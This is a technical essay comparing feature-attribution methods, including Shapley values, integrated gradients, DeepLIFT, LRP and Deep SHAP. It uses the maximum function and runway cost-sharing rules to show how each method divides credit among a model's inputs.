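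Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients often agree. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) show in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* that the two methods give identical shares for additive models with differentiable terms and for plain products such as x₁·x₂·x₃. The methods differ on x₁·x₂² and on max(x₁, x₂). Feng and colleagues also fitted neural networks to simulated data and compared the methods at 100 random points. They judged the differences not excessively big, and they recommend baseline Shapley because integrated gradients does not work on decision trees, whose output changes in jumps.

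That judgement seems too relaxed for the max function. One of their simulated models includes the term 2·max(x₅, x₆), with inputs between −1 and 2 and a baseline of 0.5. If both inputs are close to 2, this term contributes about 3 to the change in output. Integrated gradients gives all of it to whichever input is slightly larger, while the Shapley value gives each input about 1.5.

### The dispute over uniqueness

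Since so many splits are possible, a proof that only one method meets some reasonable requirements would be valuable. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that path methods are the only ones that satisfy completeness, dummy, linearity and independence from the implementation, citing a 2004 theorem by the economist Eric Friedman. They also claimed that integrated gradients is the only path method that gives interchangeable inputs equal shares. They acknowledged that averages over several paths, such as the Shapley value, can also meet all these requirements. Researchers later found counterexamples to both claims.

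Lerma and Lucas refuted the second claim, that only the straight line satisfies symmetry. The symmetry requirement applies only when two inputs have the same baseline value and the same actual value, so a method can use the straight line in those cases and a curve in all others. They call their own curve artificial and see no reason to give up the straight line.

For a maximum, though, such a curve can change the answer completely. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give another one, for inputs between 0 and 1, in which input i follows

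γᵢ(t) = x′ᵢ + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · t^((xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²)

If the scores of 5 and 4 are rescaled to 1 and 0.8, with a zero baseline, the first input is at t and the second is at 0.8·t^0.64, so the second is ahead until t reaches about 0.54. The second input therefore gets a share of 0.54 and the first gets 0.46. The man with the lower score receives more of the credit, although the method satisfies completeness, dummy, linearity and the symmetry requirement.

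Lundstrom and colleagues refuted the first claim. Friedman's theorem covers costs that never fall when demand rises and shares that are never negative. A neural network's output can fall as an input rises, so its attributions need negative shares and the theorem does not carry over. The counterexample uses f = x₁·x₂, a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 0). The path raises the second input to 1, raises the first input to 1, then lowers the second back to 0. The first input gets 1 and the second gets −1, even though the output has not changed and the second input ends where it began. This path meets all four requirements, but no average of paths without backtracking can match it, because those never give a negative share when the function never falls as its inputs rise.

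They fix this by adding a requirement called non-decreasing positivity. If the output never falls as inputs move from the baseline towards their actual values, no share may be negative. For smooth functions, the methods that satisfy this requirement along with completeness, dummy and linearity are exactly the averages over paths that never backtrack. These include both integrated gradients and the Shapley value, and for scores of 5, 4 and 0 they still allow every split from (5, 0, 0) to (1, 4, 0).

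In 2025, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn proved that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies any one of several stronger sets of requirements:

- It is the only method with a single path and no backtracking that gives interchangeable inputs equal shares and does not depend on the scale or zero point of the units.
- It is the only method that satisfies completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, the same independence from units, and proportionality. Proportionality means that if the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero, the shares are proportional to the inputs.
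- It is the only method that satisfies completeness, dummy, linearity and symmetric monotonicity. Under symmetric monotonicity, if one input's slope is never greater than another's, its credit per unit of movement is not greater either, even if the two inputs belong to different models.
- For functions that a Taylor series can represent, it is the only method that splits each product of powers in proportion to the powers and whose shares for the Taylor approximations converge to its shares for the function.

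The first three results extend to networks with ReLUs and maxima under some extra conditions, but only where integrated gradients exists. They therefore do not determine how to split credit when the inputs are tied along the whole line.

How convincing these results are depends on the added requirements. For the sum of two inputs capped at 1, with a zero baseline and inputs of 1 and 3, the straight line from the baseline reaches the cap a quarter of the way along. Integrated gradients therefore gives shares of 1/4 and 3/4, in proportion to the inputs. The Shapley value gives 1/2 each, because either input alone would reach the cap. Proportional shares make sense if the inputs are dollars in a common fund, but less sense if they are two alarms, either of which would have woken the household. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality looks more natural in cost sharing than in machine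 learning, and they think it unlikely that there is a single best attribution method.

### Methods in between

Two recent methods range from integrated gradients to the Shapley value. In *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)*, Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen (2026) put the inputs in a random order and move them in groups of m, each along a straight line. They average the resulting shares over all orders. The method gives the Shapley value when m is 1 and integrated gradients when one group contains all the inputs. Schut and colleagues prove that every group size satisfies the same eight requirements, including non-decreasing positivity, equal shares for interchangeable inputs and independence from units. These requirements therefore cannot single out integrated gradients, which is consistent with the 2025 results, since those add either a single path or a further requirement.

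In the 5-4-0 example, groups of two give about (3.67, 1.33, 0), which is between the Shapley value of (3, 2, 0) and the integrated gradients result of (5, 0, 0). The jump near a tie at 5 also shrinks, from 5 to about 1.67, because the two leading inputs move together in only a third of the orders. At an exact tie, the attribution still does not exist, because those orders have no gradient.

On three image networks, Schut and colleagues' method did best on a test that deletes the highest-credit pixels first and measures how quickly the network's score falls. The test may favour methods like theirs, which also switch pixels between the image and the baseline in groups.

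In *Aumann-SHAP*, Belahcen and Mussard (2026) instead cut the movement of each input into m equal steps, treat every step as a separate player, compute the Shapley value of each step, and add up the values for each input. With m = 1, this gives the ordinary Shapley value. For smooth functions, the shares approach integrated gradients as m grows. For x₁·x₂², with both inputs going from 0 to 1, x₁ and x₂ each get 1/2 when m = 1, and their shares approach 1/3 and 2/3 as m grows.

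Belahcen and Mussard describe the equal split as biased and the 1/3 to 2/3 split as the ground truth. But they calculate that ground truth with the integrated-gradients formula, so the comparison assumes that integrated gradients gives the right split, which is the point in dispute.

Their convergence theorem does not cover functions with kinks, but the method still works on a maximum for any finite number of steps. With scores of 5 and 4, the second man's share is 2 with one step per man and about 1.83 with two, and it falls towards 0 as the number of steps grows. With scores of 5 and 5, each man gets 2.5 for any number of steps, so the limit is also 2.5, although integrated gradients is undefined there. As with softplus, the even split comes from a symmetric choice in the method, here giving every order of the steps the same weight.

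## The Shapley value of a maximum

Unlike integrated gradients, the Shapley value uses only outputs and no slopes, so it exists even at a tie. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way for people who cooperate to divide what they earn. Each input's share is the average change in output when it moves from baseline to actual value, taken over all n! orders:

φᵢ = (1/n!) · Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

The sum runs over the orders, and P is the set of inputs before i. Within each order, the changes add up to v(all) − v(none), because each change starts from the output where the previous one ended. The averages therefore add up to the same total, as completeness requires.

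Many orders put the same inputs before i. Grouping them gives

φᵢ = Σ |S|!·(n − |S| − 1)!/n! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where S runs over every set that leaves out i, and |S| is its size. These weights make every size from 0 to n − 1 equally likely. A plain average over all sets would, as Acharya and de Raaij point out, put almost all the weight on sets that contain about half of the inputs.

In the parliament with parties of 3, 2 and 1 seats, where a bill needs four votes, the smaller parties got no credit under either one-at-a-time test, but they do under the Shapley value. The largest party completes the majority in every order except those where it comes first, so it gets 2/3, and each of the others gets 1/6.

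In the 5-4-0 example, the first man's share of 3 is halfway between his removal score of 1 and the 5 he adds alone, and the second man's share of 2 is halfway between 0 and 4. This happens whenever only two inputs matter, because each comes before the other in half of the orders.

### The uniqueness theorem

Shapley proved that no other method satisfies completeness, dummy, symmetry and linearity for every value function. The proof breaks the value function into a sum of simple ones. Each simple function equals a fixed amount, called a dividend, if all the members of a certain set are present, and zero otherwise. Dummy gives zero to everything outside the set, symmetry gives the members equal shares, and completeness makes those shares add up to the dividend. By linearity, the shares for the original function are the sums of the shares from the simple functions.

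Lundberg and Lee rely on a different version of the theorem, which Peyton Young proved in 1985. It replaces dummy and linearity with a requirement they call consistency. If a model changes so that an input's contribution rises or stays the same whichever other inputs are present, that input's share must not fall. They also require that inputs already missing get zero, and claim that this rule, completeness and consistency are enough to single out the Shapley value.

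These requirements, as stated, still need symmetry. A method that always adds the inputs in one fixed order, starting with the first man, can meet the others. Each input's share is then just one of its contributions, so the share cannot fall when all of that input's contributions rise or stay the same. The method is also complete and gives missing inputs zero, but it splits the $5 as (5, 0, 0). Symmetry rules the method out by requiring equal shares for interchangeable inputs.

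### Cutting the output into layers

A shortcut gives the Shapley value of a maximum without going through the orders. *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case* (Littlechild and Owen, 1973) studies costs where serving a group costs as much as serving its largest member. For example, a runway long enough for the largest aircraft also serves smaller ones at no extra cost, so the cost of a runway for several airlines is the maximum of what each airline's own runway would cost.

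The Shapley value matches a rule that already existed for setting landing charges. The rule divides the runway into sections, and the airlines that need a section split its cost equally. In a survey of this literature, *Cost allocation and airport problems*, Thomson (2014) remarks that people often come up with this rule on their own when they first see the problem. The rule is also a standard way to share the cost of irrigation ditches.

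The same rule divides credit for a maximum. Sort the inputs so that x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ … ≥ xₙ ≥ 0, with a baseline of zero for each. Exactly k inputs reach the layer of output between xₖ₊₁ and xₖ, so each of them gets a k-th of it. Adding up the layers that input i reaches gives

φᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ₊₁)/i + (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₊₂)/(i + 1) + … + xₙ/n

In the 5-4-0 example, only the first man reaches the layer from 4 to 5, so he gets that $1. He and the second man both reach the layer from 0 to 4, so they split that $4 equally. The shares are therefore $3, $2 and $0.

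This is the Shapley value because, when the inputs arrive in random order, the first to arrive among those that reach a given layer gets all the credit for it, and each of them is equally likely to be first. The four requirements lead to the same result. Inputs that don't reach the layer are dummies, those that do are interchangeable, and linearity lets us add up the credit from each layer.

If the inputs are 5, 5 and 0, there is one layer and the two men get 2.5 each. The shares also change smoothly near the tie. When the second man's score rises from 4.99 to 5.01, the first man's share falls from 2.505 to 2.5. With gradient times input or integrated gradients, he loses the whole $5. If no input changes by more than some amount, no share changes by more than twice that amount.

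The Shapley value also determines how to split the credit for the tie in max(x₁, x₂ + x₃) at (2, 1, 1), which symmetry left open. The first input adds 2 if it comes first, 1 if it comes second and 0 if it comes last, for an average of 1. The other two get 1/2 each, so x₁ and x₂ + x₃ each get half the credit.

The layer formula applies only when all inputs have the same baseline and none is below it. If the second man's baseline is 3 instead of 0, the output rises from 3 to 5. The first man adds 2 if he goes first but only 1 if he goes second, because the second man has already raised the maximum from 3 to 4. The first man's Shapley share is therefore 1.5 and the second man's is 0.5, while integrated gradients gives them 1.25 and 0.75.

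### Max SHAP

Lundberg and Lee describe an algorithm, Max SHAP, for computing the Shapley value of a maximum. It sorts the inputs and calculates, for each pair, the probability that one raises the maximum above the other. For M inputs, this takes on the order of M² steps, compared with M·2ᴹ for going through every subset. For a pooling patch of nine pixels, those figures are 81 and 4,608.

The probabilities are simple when all baselines are zero. Number the inputs from largest to smallest. Input i raises the maximum from xⱼ to xᵢ if, among the j largest inputs, j comes first in the order and i comes second. The probability of this is 1/(j(j − 1)). Input i raises the maximum from zero if it comes before all the others, which has a probability of 1/n. For the man who scored 5, this gives

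(5 − 4)/2 + (5 − 0)/6 + 5/3 = 3

which agrees with the layer formula. The layer formula is faster still, since after sorting it needs only a running sum.

A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, objected that the algorithm makes an assumption about baselines that does not always hold. The algorithm calculates the gain from adding an input as its value minus the larger of its own baseline and the largest value so far. But another input that has not yet been added may have a higher baseline. If the largest value so far is 2 and another absent input has a baseline of 4, adding an input with a value of 5 raises the maximum by 1, not 3.

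Lundberg and Lee wanted these shares for max pooling in Deep SHAP, their method for passing credit back through a whole network.

### Other ways to share the cost of a runway

Economists have proposed many other rules for splitting the cost of the runway, and Thomson lists about ten. The table applies six of them to two sets of scores. Under the rules with a cap, no group pays more than a runway of its own would cost.

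| Rule | Scores of 5, 4, 0 | Scores of 3, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Split each layer equally (Shapley value) | 3, 2, 0 | 1.83, 0.83, 0.33 |
| Take the same amount off every score, down to zero | 3, 2, 0 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Stay as far as possible from overcharging any group (nucleolus) | 3, 2, 0 | 1.75, 0.75, 0.5 |
| Equal shares, with a cap | 2.5, 2.5, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Shares in proportion to scores, with a cap | 2.78, 2.22, 0 | 1.5, 1, 0.5 |
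| Each pays only for what it adds to the next smaller | 1, 4, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

All six are complete, treat equal scores equally and give nothing to a score of zero, so these three requirements do not determine how to split a maximum.

Thomson reports a theorem by Hervé Moulin and Scott Shenker that singles out the layer rule without using linearity. Their extra requirement is that an agent's share does not change when other agents' needs, already at least as large as its own, increase. In the 5-4-0 example, if the scores were instead 4, 4 and 0, the two leading men would get 2 each by symmetry. Raising the first man's score to 5 must leave the second man's share at 2, so the first man gets the remaining 3.

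The extra requirement follows from consistency. The second man adds 4 if he comes first and nothing if he comes after the first man, whether the first man scores 4 or 5. His contributions are the same in both cases, so his share should be the same. The rule of equal shares with a cap violates this by raising his share from 2 to 2.5.

Another theorem, by Pradeep Dubey, uses a weak form of additivity. If the same men compete in two contests and finish in the same order both times, their shares for the combined scores must equal the sum of their shares for each contest. Only the layer rule meets this condition and gives equal shares to men with equal scores. The order has to be the same because otherwise the maximum of the combined scores may not equal the sum of the two maxima. For example, if two men score 1 and 2 in one contest and 2 and 1 in the other, the maxima sum to 4, but the combined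 scores are 3 and 3, so their maximum is 3.

### What people say when they divide the credit

Lundberg and Lee argued that a good explanation of a simple model should agree with the explanations of people who understand the model. They tested this with two stories on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In one story, 52 people divided the $5 in the 5-4-0 example. In the other, 30 people divided a sickness score of 2 between fever and cough for a patient who had both. A patient with only one of these symptoms would score 5, and a patient with neither would score 0.

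Lundberg and Lee compared the most common answer in each group with the attributions from SHAP, DeepLIFT and LIME, which fits a linear model to the function's outputs at points near the input. They report much stronger agreement with SHAP than with the other two.

The sickness story is weak evidence for the Shapley value in particular. Whichever symptom comes first adds 5 and the second subtracts 3, so each symptom's average contribution is 1. But the symptoms are interchangeable and the total is 2, so every complete and symmetric method gives 1 each. A match can count against methods that lack those properties, but it doesn't favor the Shapley value over other methods that have them.

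The money story is more informative, since an answer of (3, 2, 0) differs from both an equal split and giving everything to the winner. However, three of the rules in the table give (3, 2, 0). A participant might split the first $4 equally between the top two and give the last $1 to the winner, or take $2 off each of their scores. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 would have distinguished these rules.

The most common answer also need not be the majority's, since if 52 people give many different answers, only a handful may share the most common one. A story about money encourages people to think about what would be fair to the three men, which may be a poor guide to what someone debugging an image classifier wants to know about pixels. If asked how much the profit depended on the first man, the same participants might well have said $1, since the profit would have been $4 without him.

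### How the inputs are counted

Suppose k men score 4 instead of one. The winner still gets $1 for the top layer, but now k + 1 men share the layer from 0 to 4, so the winner's total is

1 + 4/(k + 1)

When one man scored 4, the winner's Shapley value is 3. It falls to 2 with three such men, 1.4 with nine and 1.04 with 99, and it approaches 1 as their number, k, grows. Together, the men who scored 4 get 4k/(k + 1), which approaches 4. Yet in every case the profit is $5, and it would be $4 without the winner.

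This makes sense if the copies are separate people who could each have earned the $4. It makes less sense if they are dataset columns that record the same fact. Then the winner's share depends on how someone laid out the data, even though the extra columns add no information.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) makes this point for models in general. It takes a model with inputs A and B and adds an input C that always equals B. With two inputs, A's share is half of its effect alone plus half of its effect when B is present. Adding C changes these weights to one third and two thirds. For a maximum with A worth 5 and B worth 4, A's share falls from 3 to about 2.33, as the formula above gives for k = 2. The paper notes that B might be a sensitive attribute, such as race, and C an innocuous one that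 matches it perfectly. Two fairness audits of the same model could then report different numbers, depending on whether they counted C as a separate input.

Copying every input the same number of times doesn't change the total credit that each input and its copies receive. With two men on 5 and two on 4, the pair on 5 still get $3 between them and the pair on 4 get $2. The problem comes from copying some inputs more than others.

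One remedy is to split each layer in proportion to weights. If each of the k copies has weight 1/k and the winner has weight 1, the winner gets 3 again whatever k is. But whoever sets the weights has to know which inputs are copies, because the function treats copies and separate people alike. Kumar and colleagues discuss a related proposal, which averages only over orders that place causes before their effects, so a redundant effect gets no credit. They consider the results' heavy dependence on what the analyst already knows about the causes a significant limitation.

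Under any complete and symmetric method, attributions must depend to some extent on the number of inputs, because k inputs tied at 5 must each get 5/k. But when one input is worth 5 and the others are worth 4, integrated gradients gives the largest input the whole 5, however many others there are.

### Counting only positive interactions

Chang, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, see the effect of redundancy as a fault. Their example has eight inputs, each 0 or 1:

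f = max(x₁, x₂, x₃, 4x₄) + max(6x₅, 6x₆, 6x₇, 7x₈)

When all the inputs are 1, the output is 4 + 7 = 11. In the first maximum, input 4 is alone in the layer from 1 to 4 and shares the layer from 0 to 1 equally with three other inputs, so it gets 3 + 1/4 = 13/4. In the second, input 8 is alone in the layer from 6 to 7 and shares the layer from 0 to 6 equally with three others, so it gets 1 + 6/4 = 10/4. Chang and colleagues find it counterintuitive that input 8 gets less credit than input 4, even though input 8 contributes the 7 and input 4 contributes only the 4.

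Whether this is a fault depends on the question being asked. Removing input 8 lowers the output by only 1, because three other inputs are worth 6 each, while removing input 4 lowers it by 3. The Shapley value also ranks input 4 above input 8, although input 8 raises the output more when each is added alone.

Chang and colleagues rewrite the Shapley value as an input's effect alone plus a weighted sum of its interactions with other inputs:

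φᵢ = v(i) − v(none) + Σ w(T) · Iᵢⱼ(T)

Here Iᵢⱼ(T) is the interaction between inputs i and j when the inputs in the set T are already present. The sum runs over every other input j and every set T that contains neither i nor j. The weight w(T) depends only on the size of T. The alternative, Aggregated Positive Interactions, replaces each negative interaction with zero and gives 4 to input 4 and 7 to input 8.

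For a maximum, the method reduces to the simplest test of all. Let m be the largest value in T and suppose that xᵢ ≥ xⱼ. Then

Iᵢⱼ(T) = max(m, xᵢ) − max(m, xᵢ) − max(m, xⱼ) + m = m − max(m, xⱼ)

which is never positive. All the interactions therefore drop out, and each input gets the value it has alone. In the 5-4-0 example the shares are 5, 4 and 0, which sum to 9. In the example with eight inputs they sum to 32, for an output of 11. An advantage is that copies no longer matter, because adding more inputs worth 4 does not change what any input achieves alone.

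Chang and colleagues defend giving up completeness with an argument from game theory. Players have a reason to stay in the whole group and divide its earnings only if every smaller group gets at least what it could earn alone. This is impossible when the profit is the maximum of 5 and 4, because the two players would need 9 in total and the group earns only 5. When the maximum is a cost, the condition is that no group should pay more than it would alone, which the split (3, 2, 0) satisfies. But pixels can't choose to leave an image, and the uniqueness theorem does not assume that players want to cooperate, so it is unclear why either condition should matter for an attribution.

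Negative interactions do not always indicate redundancy. In the sickness story, having both symptoms lowers the score from 5 to 2, but Aggregated Positive Interactions leaves out this drop and gives each symptom 5. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that removing every negative interaction could misrepresent inputs where a fall in the output is meaningful, and suggest that users choose how to treat such interactions based on the task.

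Their experiments used two image networks and a language model that classifies film reviews. They divided each image into 400 patches. To save time, they estimated interactions from gradients, but stable results still took about three minutes per image. In a picture of a red panda, their method concentrated the credit on the eyes, nose and front paws, while the approximate Shapley value spread it more widely. In a negative review, the approximate Shapley value picked out "hardly be", while their method picked out the whole phrase "can hardly be taken seriously on any level".

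They also added patches back in order of credit and counted how many the network needed to reproduce its original class probabilities almost exactly. Their method needed 203 patches on average, compared with 272 for Kernel SHAP, a sampling method for Shapley values, 282 for their own approximation of the Shapley value, and 343 for integrated gradients. When they compared the methods by the network's score for the class instead, Kernel SHAP sometimes did better than their method, which they suggest may be due to errors in their gradient approximation.

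The patch count is an advantage for someone who wants a short list of important regions. But the same test on the paper's eight-input example favours the Shapley value, so the patch count doesn't show that redundancy makes the Shapley value worse at finding important regions. In that example, the Shapley value gives its two highest shares to inputs 4 and 8, which together produce the full output of 11. Aggregated Positive Interactions ranks inputs 8, 5, 6 and 7 ahead of input 4, so it needs five inputs to reach 11. Evidently, either image networks behave differently from this example or the approximations affect the results.

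### The argument over linearity

Critics have also questioned linearity. Kumar and colleagues quote a game theory textbook that calls additivity "not nearly so innocent as the other two" requirements, symmetry and dummy. They note that without additivity, a method could give dummies nothing and split the output equally among all the other inputs. This method would be complete and symmetric and would give (2.5, 2.5, 0) in the 5-4-0 example. But it would give every relevant input of a linear model the same share, whatever its coefficient. They conclude that additivity is necessary for saying anything meaningful about additive models.

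They then argue that the Shapley value is just as uninformative for some models that are not additive. One example is a product of d independent inputs that each average zero, where leaving out an input means averaging over its possible values. The average output is zero until the last input is added, so each input gets an equal share, f(x)/d. If the inputs are 2 and 50, the output is 100 and each gets 50, although one is 25 times the other.

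The equal split makes sense because the expected output is zero if either factor is missing, and doubling either one doubles the output. Shares in proportion to size would also change with the units, even when the prediction stays the same. If the 2 is a length in metres, it becomes 200 in centimetres, and a model that divides by 100 to compensate makes the same prediction. Integrated gradients also splits a plain product equally from a baseline of zero. But Kumar and colleagues are right that the shares don't show which change in the data would alter the prediction most. Raising the 2 by one unit adds 50 to the output, while raising the 50 by one adds only 2.

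For a maximum, linearity has a more direct defence. For any two numbers,

max(a, b) + min(a, b) = a + b

For any a and b, max(a, b) + min(a, b) = a + b. If a is 5 and b is 4, the shares of a + b are 5 and 4 because the function is additive. The minimum is 4, and neither input can raise it above zero alone, so symmetry gives 2 to each. By linearity, the shares of the maximum are then 3 and 2. Any other split requires dividing the minimum unequally or giving up linearity. Integrated gradients divides the minimum unequally, as (0, 4), and the maximum as (5, 0). Aggregated Positive Interactions violates linearity, because its shares are 5 and 4 for the maximum and 2 and 2 for the minimum, which add up to 7 and 6, while its shares for a + b are 5 and 4.

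Linearity is also useful in practice. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, so a linear attribution method gives each feature the average of its shares in the individual trees.

Lundberg and Lee give another justification, which doesn't mention linearity. Among complete lists of shares, the Shapley values best predict the outputs for all subsets of inputs, as measured by a certain weighted sum of squared errors. In the 5-4-0 example, this sum gives equal weight to every group of one or two men. The shares of 3, 2 and 0 correctly predict the profit for the third man alone and for the first two together, but their predictions are $2 too low for each of the other four groups. For instance, they predict $3 for the first man alone, when he would earn $5.

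*Beyond Additivity* (She, 2025) proposes Sparse Isotonic Shapley Regression to reduce such errors. The method keeps the regression but first transforms the outputs with an increasing function T, chosen so that T of a group's output is close to the sum of T over its members' individual worths. It can also limit how many inputs get credit.

The maximum is one of the motivating cases. If T raises a number to a high power, a sum on the new scale is close to a maximum on the old one. With the tenth power, inputs of 5 and 4 combine to (5¹⁰ + 4¹⁰)^(1/10), or about 5.05. No increasing T can make the match exact. Since max(5, 4) = 5, T(5) + T(4) would have to equal T(5), so T(4) would have to be zero, and by the same argument so would T(3).

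The new scale produces answers that other methods already give. In the original units, the inputs get credits of 5 and 4, the same as when each is added alone, and these no longer sum to the output. On the transformed scale the credits do sum to the output, with about 90% going to the 5 and 10% to the 4. Higher powers bring this split closer to that of integrated gradients, which gives all the credit to the larger input.

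Shapley shares depend on the scale of the output, a weakness the method addresses. If the prize in the 5-4-0 example is the square of the best score, the layers run from 0 to 16 and from 16 to 25. The shares are 17 and 8, or 68% and 32%, instead of 60% and 40%. In a test on Boston house prices, changing the measure of a model's accuracy altered the ranking of the ordinary Shapley values and made several of them negative. The new method gave nearly the same pattern for both measures.

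In a simulation with 20 inputs worth 1 to 20 and their maximum as the output, the method's estimates correlated almost perfectly with the inputs' true worths on the fitted scale. On prostate cancer data, ordinary Shapley values ranked one variable third, with more than 10% of the total importance. The new method gave it almost none, in agreement with standard statistical tests. Both results concern the importance of inputs to a whole model, not to a single output. Because the method fits a new scale to each value function, the shares for a sum of two models may not equal the sum of the shares for each model.

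## Rules that pass credit back through a network layer by layer

A sort and a running sum are enough to compute the Shapley value of a single maximum, but there is no comparable shortcut for a network containing thousands of maxima and sums. One alternative is to start at the output, divide the credit at each step of the calculation, and pass the shares back until they reach the inputs. This takes about as long as computing a gradient.

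### DeepLIFT's multipliers

DeepLIFT, the method that Shrikumar and colleagues developed, runs a network on both the baseline and the actual input and records how much each neuron changes. If a neuron x changes by Δx and gets a credit of C for the change in a later neuron y, its multiplier is

m(x, y) = C / Δx

A multiplier is like a slope, except that it covers the whole distance from baseline to input. Multipliers combine by the same chain rule as slopes:

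m(x, z) = Σⱼ m(x, yⱼ) · m(yⱼ, z)

where the sum runs over the neurons yⱼ between x and z. For a weighted sum, each multiplier is the weight. For a function of one input, such as ReLU, the Rescale rule sets the multiplier to Δy/Δx, so the one input gets the whole change.

This fixes the saturation problem. In f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), as x goes from 0 to 2, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0. The multiplier is therefore 1/2, and x gets a credit of 2 · 1/2 = 1, the same as with integrated gradients.

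### Two rules for a minimum

A network can compute the smaller of two inputs as

min(i₁, i₂) = i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂)

With a zero baseline and inputs of 3 and 1, the ReLU receives 2 and returns 2, so its multiplier is 1. The first input gets 3 directly and loses 3 through the ReLU, for a total of 0, and the second gets 1. If the inputs are 1 and 3 instead, the ReLU returns 0, and the first input gets all the credit. The Rescale rule always credits only the smaller input. Shrikumar and colleagues call this misleading, because the second input affects the ReLU only when the first has pushed it above zero.

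Their remedy, the RevealCancel rule, separates the positive contributions to a neuron, Δx⁺, from the negative ones, Δx⁻. It then averages the effect of each over the two orders in which they could arrive. If x⁰ is the neuron's baseline value, the positive part gets

Δy⁺ = ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰)] + ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁻ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁻)]

and the formula for Δy⁻ swaps the two signs. For inputs of 3 and 1, the positive part is 3 and the negative part is −1. The formulas give

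Δy⁺ = ½ · 3 + ½ · 2 = 2.5

Δy⁻ = ½ · 0 + ½ · (2 − 3) = −0.5

The first input's total is 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, and the second's is also 0.5. In general, each input gets half of min(i₁, i₂), which is its Shapley value.

The same rule works for the maximum of two inputs. If the network computes it as ReLU(a − b) + b, RevealCancel splits credit for scores of 5 and 4 into shares of 3 and 2, while Rescale gives 5 and 0. When both scores are 5, RevealCancel gives each input 2.5. Rescale would divide zero by zero, so DeepLIFT uses the gradient instead, and the split again depends on the software's tie rule.

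RevealCancel does not always match the Shapley value, because inputs that push a neuron in the same direction split their combined credit in proportion to their size. For example, if a sum capped at 1 is computed as 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), inputs of 1 and 3 both push the ReLU down. RevealCancel gives them 1/4 and 3/4, as integrated gradients does, while the Shapley value gives them 1/2 each because either input alone would reach the cap.

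### A label that needs two motifs

Shrikumar and colleagues tested these rules on simulated DNA. They generated random sequences of 200 letters and inserted up to three copies of each of two motifs, short patterns to which the proteins GATA1 and TAL1 bind. Equal numbers of sequences had both motifs, only GATA1, only TAL1, and neither. They trained one network on three tasks: detecting GATA1, detecting TAL1, and detecting both together. The third task resembles taking a minimum, because both motifs must be present.

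They then looked at strong matches to TAL1 (log-odds score above 7 against random background) in sequences that contained both motifs. For the task that requires both motifs, gradient times input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with Rescale occasionally gave these matches zero or negative credit. DeepLIFT with RevealCancel always gave them positive credit. So did guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals, but it also gave TAL1 positive credit for the task of detecting GATA1.

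Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) ran a simpler test of an earlier version of DeepLIFT in *Not Just A Black Box*. The positive DNA sequences contained both GATA and CAGATG, and the negative ones contained only one. DeepLIFT highlighted both patterns, while gradient times input missed GATA.

These tests have an advantage over visual comparisons of heat maps because the researchers knew which letters determined the label, though they did not know how the network had used them. They also had to choose which layers to apply RevealCancel to. On the DNA task, it gave less noisy results when they applied it only to the last layer and used Rescale in the earlier ones, but for handwritten digits it worked better when applied to every layer.

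### Layer-wise relevance propagation and max pooling

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, passes back the output itself instead of its change from a baseline. Each neuron divides its credit, or "relevance", among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [aᵢwᵢⱼ / (Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ + ε)] · Rⱼ

Here aᵢ is the value of neuron i and wᵢⱼ is its weight in neuron j. The small number ε, which has the same sign as the sum it is added to, prevents division by zero. Relevance passes through a ReLU unchanged. At a max-pooling layer, all of it goes to the largest entry.

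*Not Just A Black Box* proves that in networks made of linear pieces, this basic version of LRP is the same as gradient times input, if ε is negligible and constants get their share of relevance. This version therefore splits the 5-4-0 example as (5, 0, 0) and has the same jumps near a tie. Later variants of LRP change the proportions, for instance by favouring positive contributions, and the equivalence doesn't apply to them.

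The 2016 version of DeepLIFT had a similar rule for a maximum, which gave the whole change in output to the largest input. As written, the rule gives two men who tie at 5 a credit of 5 each, for a total of 10. It also fails when the largest input has not changed. Suppose the first man's score is 1 in both the baseline and the actual input, while the second man's falls from 3 to 0. The maximum falls from 3 to 1 entirely because of the second man, but the rule assigns the change to the first, whose multiplier would be −2 divided by 0. In 2017, Shrikumar and colleagues listed how to pass credit through max operations as an open question.

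### Deep SHAP and the trouble with chaining

Lundberg and Lee offered an answer in the same year with Deep SHAP. The method computes exact Shapley values for each small component of a network, including each maximum, and divides each value by the change in the corresponding input to get a multiplier. It then uses DeepLIFT's chain rule to combine the multipliers. They describe the result as an approximation, and a small example shows why.

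Suppose three men score 5, 4 and 3. The exact Shapley shares of the maximum are 2.5, 1.5 and 1. But a network might first find the larger of the last two scores and then compare it with the first. In the outer step, max(5, 4), the shares are 3 and 2, so the multiplier for the inner result is 2/4 = 0.5. The inner step, max(4, 3), has shares of 2.5 and 1.5, which the multiplier halves. Comparing the first two men first gives a third answer:

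| How the network computes the maximum | Share of the 5 | Share of the 4 | Share of the 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three at once | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| max(5, max(4, 3)) | 3 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| max(max(5, 4), 3) | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

Every row adds up to 5 and every step uses exact Shapley values, but in the last row the man who scored 3 gets more credit than the man who scored 4. This happens because the chained calculation treats the first two men as a single player and divides their credit in a fixed ratio of 3 to 2, whereas the exact calculation includes orders in which the third man arrives between them.

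Image networks can have this structure. Max pooling over a four-by-four patch of pixels gives the same result as max pooling over two-by-two patches twice. Replacing one with the other would not change any of the network's outputs, but it could change the shares that Deep SHAP assigns.

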